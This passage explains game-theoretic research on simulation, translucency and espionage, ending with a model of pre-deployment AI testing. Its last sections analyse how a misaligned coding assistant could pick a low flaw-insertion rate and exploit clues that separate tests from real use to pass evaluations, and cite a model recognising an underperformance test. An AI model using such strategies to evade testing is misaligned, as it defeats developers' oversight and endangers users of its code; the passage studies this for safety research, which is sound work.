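If Bobble reveals its policy, it can commit to cooperating 80% of the time, which is just enough for Alice to trust it. If it has to reveal its action, she will trust it only when it is going to cooperate. The table compares what the agent earns on average when the observer already knows its goal.

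| What else the observer learns | Bobble | Agent in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2/3 |
| The policy | 50 | 2/3 with its best mixture, 0 if it always plays Left |
| The action | 25 | 0 |

Bobble would rather reveal its policy than its action, but Alice would rather see the action. She earns 25 if she sees it, whereas trusting a company that cooperates 80% of the time earns her nothing on average.

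### Paying to simulate the agent

In the 2023 paper, Alice can pay to simulate Bobble's system and learn what it will do. She is in the same position as a follower who can pay to see the leader's move. Bobble has to choose without knowing whether she will simulate.

Suppose simulating Bobble lowers Alice's payoff by 7. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would do better to trust it without simulating. If she always did that, Bobble would defect. If she always simulated, Bobble would cooperate and she would have no reason to simulate. An equilibrium in which Alice ever trusts Bobble must therefore include some simulation and some defection.

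Blind trust loses Alice 100 whenever Bobble defects, while simulating always lowers her payoff by 7. She does equally well either way if Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates, and earns 150 by defecting only if she trusts it blindly. It is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting if she trusts it blindly one time in six and simulates otherwise. With these probabilities, Alice averages 16.25 and Bobble 25.

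| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% of the time | 5 times in 6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | 6.25 | 25 |

Lowering the cost of simulation doesn't make Alice simulate more often. She simulates at the rate that keeps Bobble indifferent, and that rate doesn't depend on her cost because Bobble's payoffs don't. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, as the cost changes, the simulator's strategy stays the same and the simulated player's strategy changes steadily, except at a limited number of costs where the equilibrium switches. In the trust game, one switch occurs at a cost of 20, above which Alice always walks out.

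The bad outcome also remains an equilibrium. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, Alice can't recover the 7 by simulating, so she walks out, and Bobble has no reason to change. This equilibrium disappears only if someone pays Alice to simulate.

### When cheaper simulation helps and when it harms

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players when lack of trust is the only obstacle. They consider games in which both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action. If simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, and the simulated player's payoff doesn't depend on how the simulator breaks ties, the game with simulation has an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game.

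Only the simulator can gain from simulation in zero-sum games, but in other games being able to simulate can hurt the simulator, even if simulation is free and optional. In the following game, the simulator's payoff comes first.

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left gives the agent one point more than Right, whatever the simulator plays. Without simulation, the agent plays Left, the simulator responds with Down, and the simulator gets 2. Simulation adds an equilibrium in which the agent mostly plays Right, because the simulator might simulate it and would respond to Left with Down. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by 0.2, the simulator averages 0.9 in this equilibrium and the agent averages 2. The simulator would do better if it could prove that it would never simulate the agent.

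Simulation can also hurt both players when one has to keep a secret. In another of the paper's examples, two people consider starting a business that would earn each of them 100. The second partner would keep the profits in an account with a random four-letter password. The first partner could try to steal the money, but a wrong guess means prison. Without simulation, the first partner doesn't try, and both get 100.

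A first partner who can simulate the second can learn the password and take 200, leaving the second with −10. Suppose simulating costs 10, and both get nothing if the second partner refuses to take part. In equilibrium, the second partner agrees to take part only 10% of the time, and the first partner averages 10 while the second averages 0. Both would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use.

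Sometimes both players do best when simulation has an intermediate cost. If the cost is too high, the simulator may refuse to play because it expects the other player to cheat, and if simulation is free, the other player may refuse because it expects to be at the simulator's mercy.

These differences make it hard to predict how simulation will affect an unfamiliar game. If the payoffs have no special coincidences, a computer can find every equilibrium that arises when simulating lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly, in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. But Kovařík and colleagues also prove that, for games in general, it is *co-NP-hard* to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every original one. Nobody knows an efficient method for any problem that hard, and most computer scientists think none exists.

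### When the simulator learns only the odds

So far, the simulator has learned the agent's action. If the agent has a source of randomness that the simulator can't predict, simulation reveals only the agent's mixed strategy. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) show that this can remove the benefit of simulation in a simple trust game. In the game, Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice, who can pay to analyse it beforehand. Alice's payoff is again listed first.

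| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts Bob fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts Bob partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out on Bob | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If partial trust isn't an option, Alice will trust any robot that she analyses and finds to cooperate at least 83.3% of the time. Bob therefore has no reason to send one that cooperates more often. But trusting a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time earns Alice nothing on average, so she can't recover the cost of the analysis. She won't analyse the robot, and Bob can then gain by sending one that always defects. The only equilibrium outcome is that Alice walks out.

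Because partial trust gives Alice a better alternative, she now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2% of the time. Bob loses a lot if she switches to partial trust, so he does better to send a robot that cooperates just often enough to prevent this. Alice averages about 5.9 from dealing with such a robot, which is enough to justify an analysis that uses few resources.

If analysing the robot lowers Alice's payoff by 2, then in the paper's equilibrium Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects the other 8%. Alice analyses the robot 31% of the time and otherwise gives it partial trust. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, whereas both would get nothing without simulation.

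This works only if the robot can't tell full trust from partial trust. If it could, Bob could program it to defect more often when Alice trusted it only partially. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the odds can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. They also show that simulation can help when two players must agree on a joint project and then trust each other to carry it out.

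If the business partner chooses the password at random, in a way that a simulation can't predict, the simulation reveals only that the choice will be random, and the password stays secret. So in some games that combine trust with a secret like this, simulation benefits both players only if it does not reveal which action the simulated player will take.

Every Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium under this weaker form of simulation. If Bob always sends the same robot in equilibrium, Alice already knows its odds and has no reason to pay to learn them. By contrast, cheap simulation of the action can eliminate an original equilibrium, as it did in the password game.

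Bob can choose from infinitely many mixed strategies, but Kovařík and colleagues prove that a finite number of them is enough to analyse the game. That number can grow exponentially with the number of his actions. They also prove that it is *NP-hard* to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, or even for just one of them, than every original equilibrium. The exact difficulty of finding an equilibrium in which Alice simulates is still an open question.

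### When a change of mind may show

Alice has to pay for information about Bobble, but the players in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) may reveal their intentions for free. For example, two firms might each have to decide whether to sue the other. A firm gains $r$ by suing and loses $p$ if it is sued. Whatever the other firm does, suing leaves a firm $r$ better off than not suing, so standard game theory predicts that both will sue.

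But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and someone may leak it. Suppose a firm believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability $\varepsilon$, and that the other firm would then sue as well. It expects $r - \varepsilon p$ from suing and 0 from cooperating, so it cooperates when

$$\varepsilon p > r$$

If the reward is 5 and the loss is 100, a leak probability above 5% is enough to deter defection. The firms cooperate because of what they believe would happen if they changed their minds, and in equilibrium a leak may never occur to test that belief.

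In a zero-sum game, the same fear can keep an agent from making a change that would otherwise be harmless. Suppose an agent playing ordinary matching pennies intends to play heads against an observer who guesses by flipping a coin. Switching to tails would normally leave the agent's average payoff at 0, but if the observer notices the switch with probability $\varepsilon$ and then guesses tails, the average falls to $-\varepsilon$.

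Once players can believe almost anything about how others would react, few choices are clearly irrational. Halpern and Pass assume that each player is rational, believes the others would still be rational if that player switched strategies, and so on. This assumption rules out a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy. One then repeats the test with the remaining strategies.

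The test doesn't rule out cooperation between the two firms, because a firm that cooperates might get 0, while one that sues might get $r - p$. It can give a definite answer in other games. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both get the lower number in points, and whoever names the higher one gets an extra half point. Naming 1 earns at most 1 point, while any other number earns at least 1.5, so nobody names 1. With 1 gone, the same argument rules out 2, then 3 and so on, until only 10 is left.

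Halpern and Pass compare this with games in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. In these games, a program can punish a different program even if this also hurts its own player. Translucent players can't rely on such a threat if they believe the others would always respond rationally, so they can sustain fewer outcomes. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses similar beliefs, with a fixed chance that another player detects a switch, to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas.

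Solan and Yariv (1998), in *Games with Espionage*, return to paid information. Players fix their strategies in advance, and a player can buy a report, which may be wrong, on what an opponent has decided. One example is the chain-store game, in which an established store wants to deter a new competitor by threatening a price war but prefers to accommodate it once it has entered. When spying is cheap enough, some stores fight and others accommodate.

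A simple version with exact information shows why both kinds of store remain. Suppose an entrant gains 1 if the store accommodates it and loses 1 if the store fights. The store gets 2 if nobody enters, 1 if it accommodates an entrant and 0 if it fights one. If spying lowers an entrant's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which 10% of stores are committed to fighting, half the entrants spy, and the rest enter without looking. Every entrant would spy or stay out if more stores were committed to fighting, and nobody would spy if fewer were.

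Stores average 1 in this equilibrium, the same as if they all accommodated, while entrants average 0.8 instead of 1. So being able to spy can make entrants worse off without helping the stores.

According to Solan and Yariv, whether a two-by-two game has an equilibrium with spying depends on how much its payoffs under commitment differ from its payoffs without commitment. Their published article, *Games with espionage* (2004), describes all the payoffs such equilibria can produce when only one player can spy.

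### An agent that may be a copy

Simulation builds trust only if the agent can't tell it from the real game and so has to act in a way that suits both. Otherwise, the agent would cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows how this doubt can lead two AI agents to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. With Topper's payoffs, each agent gets 7 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10. Only the real agents' actions count towards the payoffs.

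Suppose first that the two agents watch a single simulation of themselves playing the game and then play it. Having seen a simulation, they know they are real and that their actions can't influence what the other agent does. They therefore defect, whatever they saw. The simulated agents can work this out, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

Now suppose each simulation begins with a simulation of its own, but every attempt to start another one has a 1% chance of failing, so the chain eventually ends. The agents in the deepest simulation act first, those one level up see what they did before acting, and the real agents act last, after seeing everything.

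An agent that has seen 40 simulations doesn't know whether it is real or in a simulation that others will watch. Given that there are at least 40 simulations, the chance that there are exactly 40 is 1%, so the agent has only a 1% chance of being real.

Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. An agent that defects first gains 3 points if it is real. If it is a copy, the agents at every higher level will defect, and its real counterpart will get 4 points instead of 7. On average, defecting changes its payoff by

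$$0.01 \times 3 - 0.99 \times 3 = -2.94$$

so the agent cooperates.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, with each level of simulation taking the place of a round. It therefore has the same wide range of equilibria, including some where both agents always defect and others where one agent forces the other to accept an unfair result, for example by insisting on defecting while the other cooperates at every tenth level.

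### Testing AI agents

A developer who tests an AI system before releasing it is running copies of it to predict what it will do later. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models a company that gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests. If the company detects no deliberate security flaw, it uses the assistant 10,000 times. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it wants to insert flaws once it is in use.

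If a misaligned assistant inserted a flaw in 1% of its tasks whatever the circumstances, it would almost never pass. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the assistant was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant that could recognise every test would behave well in all of them, so the company would learn nothing from its passing.

Suppose instead that the assistant can't tell tests from real use and doesn't remember earlier tasks. It gets 1 point for each flaw it inserts in real use and nothing otherwise. If it inserts flaws with probability $d$, its average score is

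$$(1-d)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,d$$

The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing. The score is highest when $d$ is about 1 in 1,000, which gives the assistant a 37% chance of passing. If it passes, it inserts about 10 flaws. With 2,000 tests, it would still pass about 37% of the time but would insert only about 5 flaws.

The result depends heavily on what the assistant wants. If it gets even a thousandth of a point for each task it does honestly in real use, its best policy is never to insert a flaw, because it has too much to lose by failing.

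An AI system may find a clue that reveals a test or shows that a task is real. Kovařík and colleagues extend the model to include such clues, and the extended model's formula gives the following results.

| What the assistant can recognise | Inserts a flaw when unsure | Chance of passing | Flaws if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% of the time | 37% | 10 |
| 99% of tests | 10% | 37% | 1,000 |
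| 1% of real tasks | Never | 100% | 100 |
| Everything | – | 100% | 10,000 |

If a company runs 1,000 tests, an assistant that recognises 99% of them behaves as if there were only 10. An assistant that recognises 1% of real tasks as real can misbehave only on those, and it will pass every test however many the company adds. For its tests to be informative, the company therefore has to make them realistic and also make sure that anything in real use could appear in a test.

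The company in this model releases any assistant that passes its tests. If the company knew the tests were uninformative, it might release none, so even an honest assistant could be worse off if it can recognise a test.

Software can behave differently in tests without reasoning about them. Kovařík and colleagues cite the Volkswagen cars that switched to a low-emission mode during emissions tests, and an experiment with evolving digital organisms. Researchers wanted to prevent the organisms from reproducing fast, so they measured reproduction speed in certain test periods. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly only in those periods. The paper also describes a language model, Claude 3.7, that recognised it was being tested for deliberate underperformance and then gave the correct answers.

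Kovařík and colleagues present their models as illustrations and warn against concluding that enough tests will always make an AI system safe. A misaligned system may have a way to do harm that the company can't detect, or that looks like an honest mistake. The system would choose this over behaving well, in tests and in real use, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

Testing a system also doesn't show what will happen if the developer later replaces it. Kovařík and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that the other party might hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it. Alice can trust the result of a simulation only if she knows that Bobble will use the same system with her money.
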